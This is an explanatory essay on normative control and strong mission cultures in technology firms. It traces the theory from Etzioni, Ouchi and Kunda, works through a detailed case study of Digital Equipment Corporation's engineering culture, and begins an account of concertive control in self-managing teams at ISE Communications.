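# Normative Control and Strong Mission Cultures in High-Technology Firms

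## What normative control is and how it reached high-technology firms

Normative control is a way of getting people to do what an organisation needs by shaping the experiences, thoughts and feelings that guide their actions. Suppose two engineers at the same firm are still at their desks at nine in the evening. One has stayed because a rule sets the shift until ten, or because a bonus depends on Friday's deadline, and would go home if the rule or bonus were removed. The other has stayed because the project has become part of who she is. Her friends are building the machine with her, she tells strangers about it at parties, and leaving it half working would feel like a small betrayal, so nobody needs to check when she leaves.

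Some high-technology firms govern largely through people like the second engineer. Several computer makers of the 1980s cultivated what management writers call a strong culture, meaning values and norms that members widely share and hold intensely. OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies that train the most capable AI models, present their work as serving a mission, a purpose beyond profit. Researchers disagree about what this does to staff. Some conclude that such firms mould their staff, and others that staff merely act as if they hold the beliefs their employer wants. Staff may also believe in the mission because they have good reasons to.

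### Etzioni's three powers and Kunda's definition

The basic vocabulary comes from the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who in 1961 distinguished three kinds of power that an organisation can use to hold its members. Coercive power works through force and threat. Remunerative power, which later writers often call "utilitarian", works through pay and other material rewards. Normative power works through esteem, prestige, ritual and norms, as Colling and Ceulemans (2023) note in *A Holistic View on the Opportunities and Threats of Normative Control*, their review of 79 articles on the subject. If a rule and a bonus keep an engineer at work, both are ultimately remunerative, since the penalty for breaking the rule is the loss of a wage.

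Gideon Kunda, whose fieldwork among engineers at a computer maker is a classic of the subject, turned Etzioni's category into the definition that most later writers use. *Cultural Control and the "Culture Manager"* (Grugulis, Dundon and Wilkinson, 2000) quotes it at length. Normative control is the attempt to direct people's efforts by "controlling the underlying experiences, thoughts and feelings that guide their actions". Under such control, members act in the company's interest out of commitment, identification with its goals and pleasure in the work, and neither force nor money alone explains what they do. Kunda described this as an exchange of symbolic rewards for a moral orientation to the organisation. His definition leaves open whether the attempt succeeds, and much of the later debate is about whether it does.

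### Why a laboratory needs a clan

In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, the management scholar William Ouchi (1979) used the example of a parts distributor to explain why a firm would go to the trouble of normative control when it could pay by results or write rules. The company had 22 people buying about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers, while its warehouse needed about 1,400 people to store and ship them. The buyers invited bids, and the prices gave them most of the information they needed. The warehouse foremen had no prices for picking and packing, so they watched and checked the work and gave orders within a book of rules.

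Both methods depend on measuring either what people do or what they produce. In a corporate research laboratory nobody can measure either, because no manager can write down the steps that lead to a breakthrough, and the value of a discovery may take ten, twenty or fifty years to show. Ouchi argued that such a laboratory can only recruit a few people whose long training has already taught them the right values, and keep up the ceremonies that renew those values, such as seminars, society meetings and publication.

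Ouchi named this third mechanism the clan. A year later, *Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans* (Ouchi, 1980) restated the argument with two variables: how hard it is to judge an individual's performance, and how far members' goals diverge from the organisation's. Markets can tolerate very divergent goals as long as performance is easy to judge. Bureaucracies can handle moderate levels of both ambiguity and divergence. When performance is too ambiguous for any supervisor to assess fairly, the firm can only try to align members' goals with its own. If members already want what the organisation wants, it can do without most of the auditing. Ouchi observed that firms resembling clans were typically in technologically advanced or closely integrated industries, where teams do the work and the technology changes often. Such firms therefore have a benign reason to use normative control, since outsiders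 cannot measure the work.

But socialising people into a clan takes years, and clans cope badly with turnover and with a mixed workforce. In 1979 Ouchi thought these drawbacks made the clan all but unworkable as the main form of control in a modern organisation. Evaluation inside a clan is also subtle and slow, so the whole group can drift far off course before anyone corrects it.

Ouchi also raised a moral question about how firms get committed staff. A firm can select people who already hold its values, or train those values into people who do not. He thought selection left both sides satisfied, but training could become coercive, especially for someone with few other jobs to go to, such as a middle-aged employee in a company town. He considered this danger remote as long as power inside the organisation stayed essentially democratic, but real where it became autocratic. The distinction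 between selection and training is hard to apply because firms do both, and an employee who has been there five years may not know which of her convictions she held before she joined.

### A century of swings between systems and devotion

*Design and Devotion* (Barley and Kunda, 1992) argued that American management thought has alternated since the 1870s between rational ideologies, which treat the firm as a machine and the employee as a calculating individual, and normative ones, which treat the firm as a community. The paper disputed historians' earlier account of a progression, in which employers coerced their workers until the late nineteenth century, then appealed to their self-interest with piece rates and efficient methods, and from the Depression onwards tried to win their hearts and minds. The last column of the table gives the economic phase that the paper matched to each wave of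 ideology, with dates averaged over several economists' estimates.

| Wave of management thought | Period of rise | Type | Phase of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial betterment | 1870–1900 | Normative | Contraction, 1872–1894 |
| Scientific management | 1900–1923 | Rational | Expansion, 1894–1921 |
| Welfare capitalism and human relations | 1923–1955 | Normative | Contraction, 1921–1944 |
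| Systems rationalism | 1955–1980 | Rational | Expansion, 1944–1971 |
| Organisational culture | 1980 onwards | Normative | Contraction, from 1971 |

Employers in the first wave were already trying to shape workers' character in the 1870s. Railway magnates paid for branches of the Young Men's Christian Association along their lines, 39 of them by 1879, in the hope of a sober and reliable workforce. George Pullman, who built railway carriages, built a town for his employees. Reformers of the time blamed industrial unrest on workers' lack of thrift, diligence and moderation, and held that employers had a duty to instill these qualities. In 1894 Pullman's workers went on a violent strike, which damaged the movement's reputation.

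By about 1980, American firms were losing ground to Japanese and West German competitors, and a growing share of their staff were professionals who were loyal to their occupation rather than the firm and whose expertise supervisors could not easily check. Popular writers credited Japanese success to employees' commitment, and three bestsellers popularized ways to build it: Ouchi's *Theory Z* (1981), Peters and Waterman's *In Search of Excellence* (1982) and Deal and Kennedy's *Corporate Cultures* (1982). Barley and Kunda recount that these and similar writers advised managers to become high priests of the company's values, appoint heroes and manufacture legends. Deal and Kennedy estimated that a strong culture could gain a company one or two hours of productive work per employee per day. Peters and Waterman, who presented 3M as an excellent company, cited an analyst who compared its employees'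 conformity on core beliefs to that of a brainwashed political sect.

To explain the swings, Barley and Kunda argued that Western culture holds two incompatible pictures of social order, one of a community with shared values and one of an association of self-interested individuals. Any theory of management that stresses one can be accused of neglecting the other, so when it disappoints, people turn to its opposite. To explain the timing, Barley and Kunda drew on "long waves", cycles of growth and slowdown of roughly fifty years that some economists find in Western economies. During an upswing, new technology makes investment in machinery profitable, and managers take an interest in systems. When the return on capital falls, they turn to labour and take an interest in commitment. Barley and Kunda also tested a rival idea, that managers appeal to community when workers are restive. Figures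 on strikes and new unions did not support it, because scientific management flourished in a period of very frequent strikes and the culture wave arrived while labour militancy was declining.

The changes in rhetoric fit the turns in the economy reasonably well. In four of the five cases the rhetoric turned between two and eleven years after the economy did, and in the other it turned two years before. But five cases are not many, and economists disagree by more than a decade about when some of the long waves ended. Barley and Kunda also qualified their claim. They studied what people wrote about management, left open how far managers put it into practice, and thought that rational ideas had probably always been more common than normative ones and more closely tied to practice.

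Bodrozic and Adler (2018), in *The Evolution of Management Models*, also object that a pendulum cannot explain why one normative wave differs from the next, such as why the wave of 1890 brought libraries and company housing while that of 1985 brought quality and culture programmes. They argue that each technological revolution produces a new model of management, whose side effects then provoke a second model to repair them. Culture and quality programmes would then have repaired problems created by the large corporation of strategists and divisions, and would be more its complement than its opposite. This seems to explain the content of each wave better than the pendulum does. It also makes it less surprising that devotion persisted when the return to rationalism that Barley and Kunda predicted arrived in the 1990s as "business process reengineering", the redesign of work around information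 technology.

ConsultancyCo, a pseudonymous British company that made software for telephony, IT and security, illustrates how the culture wave looked once established in an ordinary technology firm. Twelve friends started the company in 1993. By 1998, when Grugulis and colleagues studied it, it had about 150 employees and a "culture manager" with a yearly budget of £250,000. She organised weekends away, nights in the pub, sports days and a barge trip in fancy dress, often with families along. "We don't want people coming to work, doing their job and going home," she told the researchers. Staff had a good deal of freedom in how they did their work but less in how they spent their evenings, since attendance was voluntary only in name and the firm expected people to enjoy themselves. According to the researchers, recruitment, pay and the design of interesting jobs mattered at least as much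 as the culture programme.

### Premise control

Commitment explains why the second engineer stays late, but not how she knows what to do when nobody has told her. Herbert Simon, the economist and organisation theorist, gave the first half of an answer in the 1940s. He argued that a decision is a conclusion drawn from premises, some about facts and some about what is worth pursuing. Nobody can work out every premise afresh, so people at work take many of them from the organisation, such as what customers want, which risks count and what the firm is for. A manager who has settled these premises can therefore let employees draw the conclusions themselves.

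Communication scholars Phillip Tompkins and George Cheney added the second half in the 1980s. They drew on Aristotle's enthymeme, an argument with a missing premise that the audience fills in. "Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal" works on anyone who already believes that all men are mortal. In an organisation, the manager need only mention the facts. Members who identify with the organisation supply the rest of the argument themselves, and they are unlikely to dispute the premise because it is hard to challenge something nobody has stated.

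This is premise control, which means influencing the assumptions people reason from so that they reach the desired decision by themselves. Ouchi, drawing on economics, described a similar idea, which he called "a very elegant and complete form of control". He wrote that a clan's traditions can form an implicit theory of how the organisation should work, and that a member who understands the theory can deduce a rule from it for any decision.

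In an invented example, a firm makes routing software for ambulances, and its founder likes to say that people die every week the product is unavailable. Three days before a release, an engineer named Mara finds a rare fault that could send a vehicle to the wrong address. Her manager remarks only that a full test would take three weeks. Mara reasons that people would die during the delay, so the team should ship now and patch later. Nobody told her to skip the test. She applied the founder's belief herself, and it decided the outcome. If the founder had instead liked to say that a wrong address kills someone, the same remark from her manager could have led her to delay the release and run the test.

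A premise can be true even if an employer planted it, so Mara may be right. If the ambulances' present system is much worse than the faulty new one, she has made the right decision, and an outsider with the same facts would agree with her.

### What staff can think and what they can say

Mara's colleague Tom has believed for a month that the release should wait. He keeps quiet because when someone last proposed a delay, colleagues stopped asking her to lunch. Mara and Tom both ship without objecting, but their situations differ. An option is *thinkable* when staff see it as a serious possibility. It is *sayable* when they can voice it at work without expecting harm to their standing, career or friendships. Delay is barely thinkable for Mara, who could list it if asked but never seriously considers it. For Tom, it is thinkable but not sayable.

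Limits on what people can think and limits on what they can say can exist separately because they have different causes. What people can think depends on their premises, the information that reaches them and whom the firm hired in the first place, while what they can say depends on how bosses and colleagues treat those who speak. A firm could hold an open forum every Friday, punish nobody, and still hear no objections because none has occurred to anyone. The two kinds of limit also reinforce each other. If everyone in Tom's position stays silent, the people who join next year never hear the case for delay and may not think of it themselves.

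This makes belief hard to measure from outside. At ConsultancyCo, 89% of those who answered the researchers' survey said that they were fully committed to the company, and 95% said that their colleagues were. They may have been sincere, since the jobs were interesting and well paid, or they may have said what the firm expected of them. The gap between the two figures is too small to be strong evidence in a company of that size, but it is in the direction one would expect if some staff were feigning a belief that their colleagues thought was real.

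### Four camps

Scholars have addressed this uncertainty in different ways. Colling and Ceulemans sort the 79 articles in their review into four streams, each dominant for roughly a decade.

The *cultural optimists* of the 1970s and 1980s, including Ouchi and the bestselling authors, held that a strong culture raises loyalty and productivity and reduces the need for supervision. The *cultural critics* of the 1990s doubted that managers could engineer something as deep as culture so easily, disliked the commercial motive, and above all feared what would happen if it worked. Hugh Willmott saw a totalitarian tendency in companies that set out to make employees think alike. The critical work also includes James Barker's concept of "concertive control", in which team members police one another in the name of values they agreed on. The critics tended to claim both that culture programmes do not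 work and that they threaten freedom of thought, and these claims are in some tension.

The *cultural sceptics* of the 2000s criticised that weak point. They argued that employees see what the firm is doing and either resist quietly or knowingly go along with the culture in exchange for autonomy and pleasant working conditions. Colling and Ceulemans count the ConsultancyCo study in this group, although that study expresses considerable concern about the employer's colonising of free time.

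In the 2010s, the *neo-critics* noticed that many firms had stopped asking staff to be alike. They now told employees "just be yourself" and encouraged them to bring their hobbies, friendships, politics and sense of humour to the office. Peter Fleming and Andrew Sturdy called this *neo-normative control*. Instead of asking people to take on the company's identity, as the older kind did, the firm invites them to express their own, and then draws on the social and emotional skills that they used to keep for private life. The neo-critics argue that people who feel free are less likely to notice control or resist it. In the terms used above, "be yourself" widens what is sayable about oneself, but it may not widen what is sayable about the product or the strategy.

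These positions rest on less evidence than their proponents' confidence suggests. Most of the articles that Colling and Ceulemans found from the 1970s to the 1990s are conceptual, so the optimists and the critics conducted much of their dispute without field data. Qualitative studies did not outnumber conceptual ones until the 2000s, and quantitative studies are still a minority. As the review describes them, none of the four camps clearly accounts for employees who have examined the mission and found it sound. The optimists come closest, but they value commitment for how it benefits the firm and hardly consider whether the mission is true or worthwhile.

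## Digital Equipment Corporation: engineers governed by company culture

In the mid-1980s Gideon Kunda, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), spent about a year among the engineers of a large American computer maker that he called "Tech". Writers on management admired the company for its informality and the freedom it gave its staff. Kunda's *Engineering Culture* (2006), first published in 1992, is based on his stay, and both critics and sceptics of corporate culture have relied on it since.

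In a short 1995 essay, also called *Engineering Culture*, Kunda distanced himself from both the optimists and the critics of corporate culture. He thought both told rather grand stories, and he wanted to see how people used the culture from day to day.

He sat in on meetings and training sessions, interviewed people at length and collected what the company wrote about itself. Most of the people he followed were engineers and managers in the engineering division. He was as interested in the managers as in the engineers, because they also had bosses and had to show commitment.

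### Why Tech is almost certainly DEC

Kunda gave pseudonyms to the company and everyone in it. The best clue to the company's identity is a manual that Reesa Abrams, an employee of Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), wrote to help colleagues navigate DEC's culture. *A Study in Corporate Cultures* (1984) ends with a list of writings about DEC, and in the 1988 revision the list includes Kunda's doctoral thesis. Abrams also identified DEC as "Chipco" in a listed book by the management scholar Rosabeth Moss Kanter and as "Action" in one by Edgar Schein. She dated Kunda's thesis to 1986. MIT issued the thesis, *Engineering culture* (1987), a year later, but the library's record also gives a copyright date of 1986.

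Other evidence also suggests that Tech was DEC. One of Kunda's two thesis advisers was Schein, who worked as a consultant to DEC's founder and top managers from 1966 to 1992. The president of Tech urged people to "do what's right", which is close to DEC's favourite phrase, "do the right thing". All this is circumstantial, but it would be odd for an employee to put a thesis about another firm on a reading list about her own.

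Ken Olsen and Harlan Anderson founded DEC in 1957. It made its name with minicomputers, which were small and cheap enough for a laboratory or a department to have its own. Schein writes in *DEC Is Dead, Long Live DEC* (2003) that it became the second-largest computer company in the United States, with about 100,000 employees and sales of $14 billion at its peak. Its headquarters were in an old woollen mill in Maynard, Massachusetts. Several of DEC's internal papers on culture survive, so readers can compare Kunda's account with the words its own staff used.

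### The culture in writing

Abrams adopted an academic definition of culture as the basic assumptions that a group teaches its new members are "the correct way to perceive, think, and feel". This is very close to Kunda's definition of normative control, but Abrams meant it as friendly advice. She said openly that she wanted employees to see that they themselves were responsible for understanding the culture, getting involved, getting committed and making the company successful.

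The longest part of the manual is a glossary. To "sign up" is to commit emotionally to a project and give it more than the standard amount of energy. Abrams explained that managers try to get their people to sign up because they believe it leads to better products, and that not doing it is a sure way to lose. "Buy-in" is the support that anyone with an idea needs from interested colleagues before the idea can move forward. "Ownership" means being responsible for your piece of the work, however small, and for finding whatever you need to finish it.

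"Do the right thing" was possibly the most common phrase at DEC. Employees had to decide what was right for the corporation, for their part of it and for themselves, and then commit to it and do it. Schein calls the phrase a licence both for insubordination and for leadership. It is an unusual case of premise control, meaning influence over the assumptions people reason from. Unlike a founder's repeated reminder that people die without the product, it doesn't tell engineers what to care about. It does lead them to assume that they are responsible for the plans they choose and can't blame a boss if those plans fail. The sayings that Abrams collected from DEC's early leaders include a similar one, "He who plans executes."

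Colleagues determined much of what the company left unspecified. An engineer without buy-in got no resources, and buy-in depended heavily on personal reputation. According to Abrams, people damaged their reputations by being dishonest, failing to produce, burning out or "being negative". The manual quotes leaders who wanted people to feel free to challenge decisions openly without fear of losing their jobs, and it uses "push back" approvingly for responding to an idea or going over the head of a superior who has rejected one. But it also warns that a reputation for negativity limits a person's opportunities. Engineers would have had to judge for themselves when pushing back would be seen as being negative.

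Abrams also listed "productive" and "non-productive" responses in two columns. The productive employee "gets paid to play and call it work", while the non-productive one "works for a living". By the manual's standard, someone who did her job competently for a wage and went home had the wrong attitude to her work. This was a demanding standard, and an employer could not impose it through an ordinary employment contract.

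Material rewards still mattered. Abrams called stock options "the ultimate reward for success" and an indicator of how much the company valued someone over time. DEC did not publish who received them, and discussing it was taboo, even though in principle anybody at the company could walk through any door to talk about anything.

### The people who spread it

Kunda noticed that employees received the written culture from senior managers speaking as the people in charge, in-house culture specialists speaking as experts, and academics and journalists speaking as supposedly neutral outsiders. *Engineered Culture and Normative Control*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode about Kunda's book, likewise lists carefully staged messages from leaders, trained culture experts and internal publications among the company's methods. One engineering manager told Kunda that you could not force engineers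 to do things because they had to want to, so he hoped they would acquire the religion without knowing how.

Abrams and Heiser's *A Study in Corporate Cultures* (1985), subtitled "Herospeak", is a companion to Abrams's manual and shows how this worked at DEC. Abrams interviewed six admired engineers so that younger employees could see what the company valued. Bill Johnson, who also gave speeches on the company's culture, paid for the study and chose the six. He talked about heroes as a means of steering engineers. When Abrams asked him how a company gets heroes, he said that management has to value what they do and say so. Up to 1978, he told her, an engineer became a hero by building something different from what everyone else at DEC was building. The company now needed people who made its products work together, and he thought there were no new heroes because hardly any senior managers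 valued that work.

Outsiders' accounts of DEC's culture were also useful to the company. Abrams's reading list includes *In Search of Excellence*, several academic theses and a guide to good employers that called DEC an "Eden for engineers". An employee who doubted what managers said about the culture could read much the same thing from a professor. The list later included Kunda's own thesis, blandly described as a study of how engineering works through its cultural constructs. This looks like a company absorbing its critics, although it might only show that Abrams read widely and didn't object to criticism.

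### How an objection ran its course

People voiced the company's ideology at many gatherings, which Kunda called presentational rituals. Senior managers presented it in talks, where most of the audience listened. Trainers at workshops for newcomers got the participants talking. In ordinary team meetings, engineers argued about schedules and designs, and the slogans came up in passing, often as jokes.

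In one induction workshop, the trainer asked participants to describe the culture, and they came up with much of the official version themselves. She then warned them that there could be a lot of pain in the system, and told them not to live off vending machines for a year or let the company drain them. She had once spent a year shut away writing code and knew what burnout was like. She advised them to keep a balance, since work done after nine or ten hours was not worth much.

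The newcomers had now heard one of the company's own trainers make a serious charge against it, which must have made her seem honest. But she advised them on how to ration their own effort, and once they had accepted this advice as sensible, the question of whether managers were asking too much had no obvious place in the discussion. This is ritualised dissent, in which someone voices an objection on an occasion that allows for it, and the response turns it into a reason to manage oneself better, so no one has to be silenced. The trainer may well have been sincere, and her advice was good.

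Abrams described a similar sequence for engineers who made proposals. Employees called it the "valley of the shadow of Digital". A person who has just arrived or taken on a new task first goes through the "walk on water" stage, named for the amount of encouragement he gets from colleagues. If he then makes a proposal without having prepared the ground, the meeting goes badly and he may get "beat-up", the local term for being overpowered in an argument. He falls into the valley, where colleagues console him with stories of their own falls, and he eventually considers what he could have done differently. Some people never take a risk again, and a few leave, but most recover and return, in Abrams's words, as "a wiser employee".

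Abrams said she had been through the valley herself and had since learned to do more homework about support. The story must have comforted people, and it would often have been accurate, because many rejected proposals are bad or badly prepared. But it explains every rejection as the proposer's misreading of the system, even when the proposer was right and the meeting was wrong.

She dealt with broader disagreement in much the same way. She told employees to expect dilemmas such as feeling strongly that a process or philosophy in their group was wrong when both their supervisor and manager disagreed, and she offered no right answer. She suggested that readers whose experience of DEC did not match her description ask whether the problem was one of "fit" and what they could do to change things. On a nearly empty page, she asked who can initiate change and answered, "You can." This probably both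 gave junior staff some real power and made them responsible for resolving their own complaints.

### Embracing the role and stepping back from it

Kunda borrowed two terms from the sociologist Erving Goffman to describe how people lived with this culture. Role embracement means taking on the identity that the firm offers, and role distancing means showing, by irony or detachment, that one is more than that identity. In Goffman's example, a small child rides a merry-go-round in earnest, while an older child rides it holding on with one hand and looking bored, to show that he is too big for it.

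Kunda found that engineers at Tech both embraced the company's culture and distanced themselves from it, and that the same person might do both within a conversation. An engineer would talk warmly about a product and the team that built it, and a little later make fun of the president's sayings. Some engineers dismissed the culture as propaganda. Others analysed it with an anthropologist's detachment, or took the common-sense view that a job was a job. In a comment on the book printed by its publisher, the sociologist W. Richard Scott summed up the finding by saying that cultural pressure affects employees even though they often know they are being manipulated and keep a mental distance.

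Engineers could mock the culture without violating its official values, which included honesty, informality and the freedom to be oneself. Their mockery showed that the culture was as open as the company claimed. Managers joined in the joking. Kunda concluded that members judged one another on how well they handled both belief and irony. They saw colleagues who were never ironic as naive and those who were always ironic as disloyal, and they expected a competent member to know when to stop joking.

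The papers from DEC support this. Abrams subtitled her manual "The Myth" and the companion volume "The Reality". Her glossary has an entry for a "window-in-the-door policy", supposedly introduced after someone found a couple misbehaving behind a closed door. It also defines "NOP", programmers' shorthand for an instruction that does nothing, as a name for an unproductive colleague. The six heroes complained at length in a document copyrighted by DEC. They said that engineers did not trust one another or the sales force, that management was a caste system and that the company built teams around "proven losers". One of them valued DEC for its tendency toward anarchy.

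DEC was open, yet each of the six engineers first tested the interviewer, Abrams noted, "to make sure I was safe to talk with". They were among the most respected engineers in the company, a senior colleague had picked them, and the paper merged their remarks so that readers could not tell who had said what. A newcomer with a low-status project presumably had more reason to be careful.

Kunda concluded that members constantly balanced enthusiasm and cynicism and grew unsure which of their feelings were authentic. Colleagues responded well to both, so either could be a performance. Because irony was part of the role, an engineer could not easily use it to find out what she really thought. The engineers Kunda met clearly saw the attempt to control them, unlike the true believers some critics imagine, but he did not think this awareness freed them.

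### Burnout, and the people nobody tried to convert

Burnout was the most visible harm. At Tech, burning out and coming back could earn people some respect, but it also marked them as unreliable. At DEC, "burnout" was the ordinary word, but people preferred "walking wounded" when they blamed the system more than the individual. Even so, Abrams warned that burning out would damage a person's reputation, because colleagues wanted to be sure they could rely on him. An exhausted engineer therefore had good reason to keep quiet until it was too late to avoid burning out.

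The culture also made overwork hard to refuse. Success brought invitations to join committees and advise other projects, which people called "riding the wave". Each invitation was flattering and optional, but Abrams said the number of them was one cause of burnout. She recommended learning to say no gracefully.

Nobody knows how common burnout was. Kunda's interviews, observations and collected stories are good evidence of what burnout meant to engineers, but they cannot show how many burned out. Talking About Organizations describes the company as breaking its people's lives, but the record from DEC is more mixed. Abrams had seen the informal "safety net" of friends and contacts rescue an employee who had burned out, and she reported that few people left the company. Some of the six heroes worked long hours and weekends, while others kept to a regular week.

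Kunda found that the company made little effort to win the emotional commitment of secretaries, temporary workers and others of low status. They worked alongside the engineers as typists, cleaners and guards, but the talks and workshops were not meant for them, and the company managed them by the older methods of pay, rules and supervision. In a comment on the book printed by its publisher, the MIT economist Michael Piore counted this exclusion among the drawbacks of the new kind of workplace, along with the fate of those who become overcommitted.

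Abrams listed "We are all one family" first among DEC's assumptions, but most of her advice makes sense only for people who can choose projects, form committees and decide how to spend the day. The glossary lists secretarial support as something a group provides, along with the budget and the paychecks. This pattern fits Ouchi's argument that firms turn to shared values where nobody can measure the work, since a supervisor can check typing far more easily than the design of an operating system. It also means that normative control was partly a privilege, because the people it left out avoided the pressure to love the company but went without the autonomy, the interesting work and the chance of stock options.

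### Whether a cynic is under control

*Working at a Cynical Distance* (2003), by Peter Fleming and André Spicer, discusses Kunda's engineers, among other cases, to explain how a company's culture can affect employees who see through it. Following the philosopher Slavoj Žižek, Fleming and Spicer argue that ideology can reside in what people do. Most writers had assumed that it works through belief, so that a cynical employee has at least partly escaped it. But an engineer who jokes about signing up, and then signs up, behaves as a believer would. Fleming and Spicer's best-known example is a McDonald's worker who wears a T-shirt insulting the company under the uniform and still serves customers efficiently. They suggest that private disbelief may even help the employer, because people who feel inwardly free have less reason to try to change their circumstances.

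This argument explains how a company can tolerate constant mockery without losing output, and it gives researchers a reason not to count every joke as resistance. But it applies better to serving hamburgers than to designing computers. A manager can see whether a customer has been served, so it hardly matters what the server thinks. DEC relied on commitment because managers often could not see whether an engineer had done the work well. A cynic can imitate the visible signs of commitment, such as late hours and enthusiasm at meetings, but imitation does not explain why she would track down a fault that nobody else would have noticed. If Kunda's cynics did that kind of work too, they must have cared about something, even if it was not the company's culture.

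The sceptics' simpler explanation is that engineers like building things, and they put up with the speeches because DEC paid them well and let them build what they wanted. The heroes' remarks support this. One said he was still there because he could stand up with an idea, follow it through and guide his own destiny. Others mentioned good colleagues and the satisfaction of seeing customers use what they had made. They did not expect to be fired, although one said the place still built up a lot of tension. They had also clearly kept their own judgement, since they thought many of the company's projects misguided and reported that people succeeded by breaking rules.

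Schein offers evidence against the idea that people were merely performing. He found that almost all employees responded well to the culture, and that most absorbed its values and took them to other employers. In 2001, three years after DEC stopped being an independent company, about 200 former staff attended a two-day conference to look back on it, though they no longer had anything to gain by pretending. However, people who hated DEC would have been unlikely to come, and Schein was not a neutral observer after 26 years as its consultant. Fond memories also don't show whether the culture shaped these people or simply suited them.

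Each account seems to be right about a different part of the evidence. Kunda's engineers had plainly thought about whether the company was manipulating them, which counts against the strongest version of the moulding thesis. The sceptics best explain why the engineers stayed. But the culture does seem to have shaped a less conspicuous assumption, that individuals are responsible for their own success and failure. The trainer's warning, the story of the valley and the "You can" page all rest on it. This assumption flattered people, and they questioned it far less than they joked about the slogans, perhaps because it did not sound like one.

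### What happened to the company

DEC's sales were still $14 billion in 1992, but the company was in financial trouble, and Olsen resigned that year. Robert Palmer took over, and Compaq, a maker of personal computers, bought the company in 1998.

Schein thinks DEC's culture was a large part of the reason for its decline. The culture was excellent for inventing new kinds of machine. But when customers began to want cheap standard products, DEC needed to pick a few projects and drop the others, which was very hard when every group pursued what it thought was right. Schein accepts that the usual explanations, such as missing the personal computer, arrogance, weak accounting and an ineffective board, are all partly true. He is puzzled about why intelligent and articulate people failed to act on problems everybody could see.

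People at DEC knew about these problems in 1985 and, with some precautions, could talk about them. Abrams and Heiser quote engineers complaining that nobody would decide whether a project mattered, and that four or more groups would work on the same task from their own perspectives. One engineer wished for a marketing strategy that lasted longer than a quarter. Another admitted to assuming that customers were like DEC's own engineers. DEC lacked someone with both the authority and the will to choose. "Push back" gave everybody the right to object to a decision, but it did little to help engineers who were complaining that nobody made decisions.

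DEC's culture may explain only part of its decline. Most of its rivals in minicomputers also declined as personal computers spread, and they did not all share that culture. Gordon Bell, DEC's main technical architect until he left in 1983, wrote in *What happened?* (2003) that the laws of computing that tested DEC will test other companies too. Schein raises the possibility that DEC could have survived only by giving up its values, and asks whether the company or the culture was worth more, a question that shareholders and former engineers might well answer differently.

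### From one engineering division to other firms

Kunda revisited the company's fortunes and his own arguments in a new final chapter for the 2006 edition. By then the conditions he had observed were less typical. In *Managers, Markets, and Ideologies* (2005), he and Galit Ailon-Souday argued that many managers had moved on to "market rationalism," in which firms want a lean, flexible workforce and no longer promise much loyalty in return. The engineers at Tech had worked for a growing company that seldom dismissed anyone, and this security made its demanding culture easier to tolerate and joke about.

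The study also depends heavily on one observer. In *Reflections on becoming an ethnographer* (2013), Kunda wrote that his interpretation drew on symbols and experiences from his whole life, well beyond any training in social theory. Another researcher in the same meetings might have seen less instability and more fun. The papers from DEC confirm in some detail how the company's culture worked, including the slogans, the in-house experts, the talk of burnout and the tolerance of irony. But they cannot confirm what Kunda said about the inner lives of engineers, which is the most original and least certain part of the book.

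Some of DEC's cultural dynamics seem to occur in other firms too. Schein and Schein, in *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (2016), call DEC an old case but report that they still saw the same dynamics in companies they had observed more recently, especially start-ups built around a technology. This is their judgement as experienced consultants, and they did not measure it.

DEC told its employees how to work and how to treat one another, and it promised them freedom, good products and fun. Its greatest difference from many later firms is that it did not ask employees to believe that lives or the future of the world depended on their work. An engineer could make fun of "do the right thing" without offending anyone outside the company. The same joke would probably be harder to make at a company whose staff believed that strangers would be harmed if they failed.

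## ISE Communications: a team that turned shared values into rules

DEC's slogans came from its leaders, so an engineer who mocked them was mocking somebody else's idea. At ISE Communications, a small American manufacturer of electronic circuit boards, the workers made most of the rules themselves. James Barker, an organisation researcher, described how they did this in *Tightening the Iron Cage* (1993). He called the way colleagues policed one another concertive control, a term from Tompkins and Cheney, the theorists of premise control.

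ISE is a pseudonym. Gill recounts in *The Significance of Suffering in Organizations* (2019) that the firm employed 150 people, a cross-section of the local working class, and made boards for the telecommunications industry. It had been a division of a large corporation, which sold it to its managers in the 1980s. Competition soon threatened its survival, and in 1988 the vice president for manufacturing introduced self-managing teams. Each team could make its own decisions as long as they fit the company's values.

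Barker spent about 275 hours on his fieldwork from 1990 to 1992, watching the teams at work and in meetings and conducting 37 long interviews. His later book, *The Discipline of Teamwork* (1999), draws on the same fieldwork. Because he arrived about two years after the change, he reconstructed the teams' beginnings largely from what people remembered.

### From a value to a rule about lateness

ISE's vision statement called for every worker to be a self-manager who took responsibility for the company's performance and the quality of the work, but it did not specify what this meant day to day. The teams worked that out in the first of Barker's three stages, when a core group of workers agreed on the values that mattered to them, helped them do their work and gave them pride in it.

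At this stage the team hardly needed a rule about punctuality. Its members felt responsible for shipping their boards on time and could see that this took everyone at the bench. They had talked this through, so they knew why they should arrive on time and why they might have to stay late when an order was behind schedule.

In the second stage, ISE took on newcomers, many of them temporary workers, who had missed these discussions. The older members told them that a good team member comes in on time and stays when the team needs help, but didn't explain the reasoning behind this. Punctuality had become a norm that newcomers had to meet. They had a strong motive to meet it, since their teammates' opinions affected their chances of a permanent job.

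In the third stage, the teams turned these norms into explicit rules, which they wrote down and enforced. When a few members of one team kept coming in late, the others set a guideline that anyone who was late a third time, and did nothing to correct it, would be out. A supervisor in the old factory might have posted much the same rule, but now teammates enforced it and could trace it back to their own beliefs.

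The team enforced such norms. Joey, a temporary worker, worked hard but tended to wander across the shop to socialise, and his teammates had him dismissed.

Gill suggests that workers who had escaped one set of rules wrote another because written rules made the team's values easier to understand and made it clearer what to reward and punish. The rules must also have saved time, because a growing team cannot debate its philosophy with every new member. But a rule is less flexible than the reason behind it. Someone who cares about shipping on time can see that a colleague with a sick child deserves some leeway, while a rule that counts late arrivals applies equally to that colleague and to someone who overslept.

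### Why the team was stricter than a supervisor

The sociologist Max Weber feared that rational rules would one day enclose people like an iron cage. Barker concluded that self-managing teams tightened this cage. One worker told him that he used to talk to his neighbour when the boss was not around, but now the whole team was around him and watching what he did. Unlike a supervisor, teammates are present all day, and because they do the same work, they can tell a real difficulty from an excuse.

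Barker also thought this control was harder to see. A worker can easily recognize a supervisor's order as an order, but ISE's rule about lateness seemed to follow from fairness and responsibility, which the workers had learned to value long before they joined the firm. To reject the rule, they would have had to argue against their own values. Barker described their dignity and sense of self as "invested" in the success of a discipline they had created.

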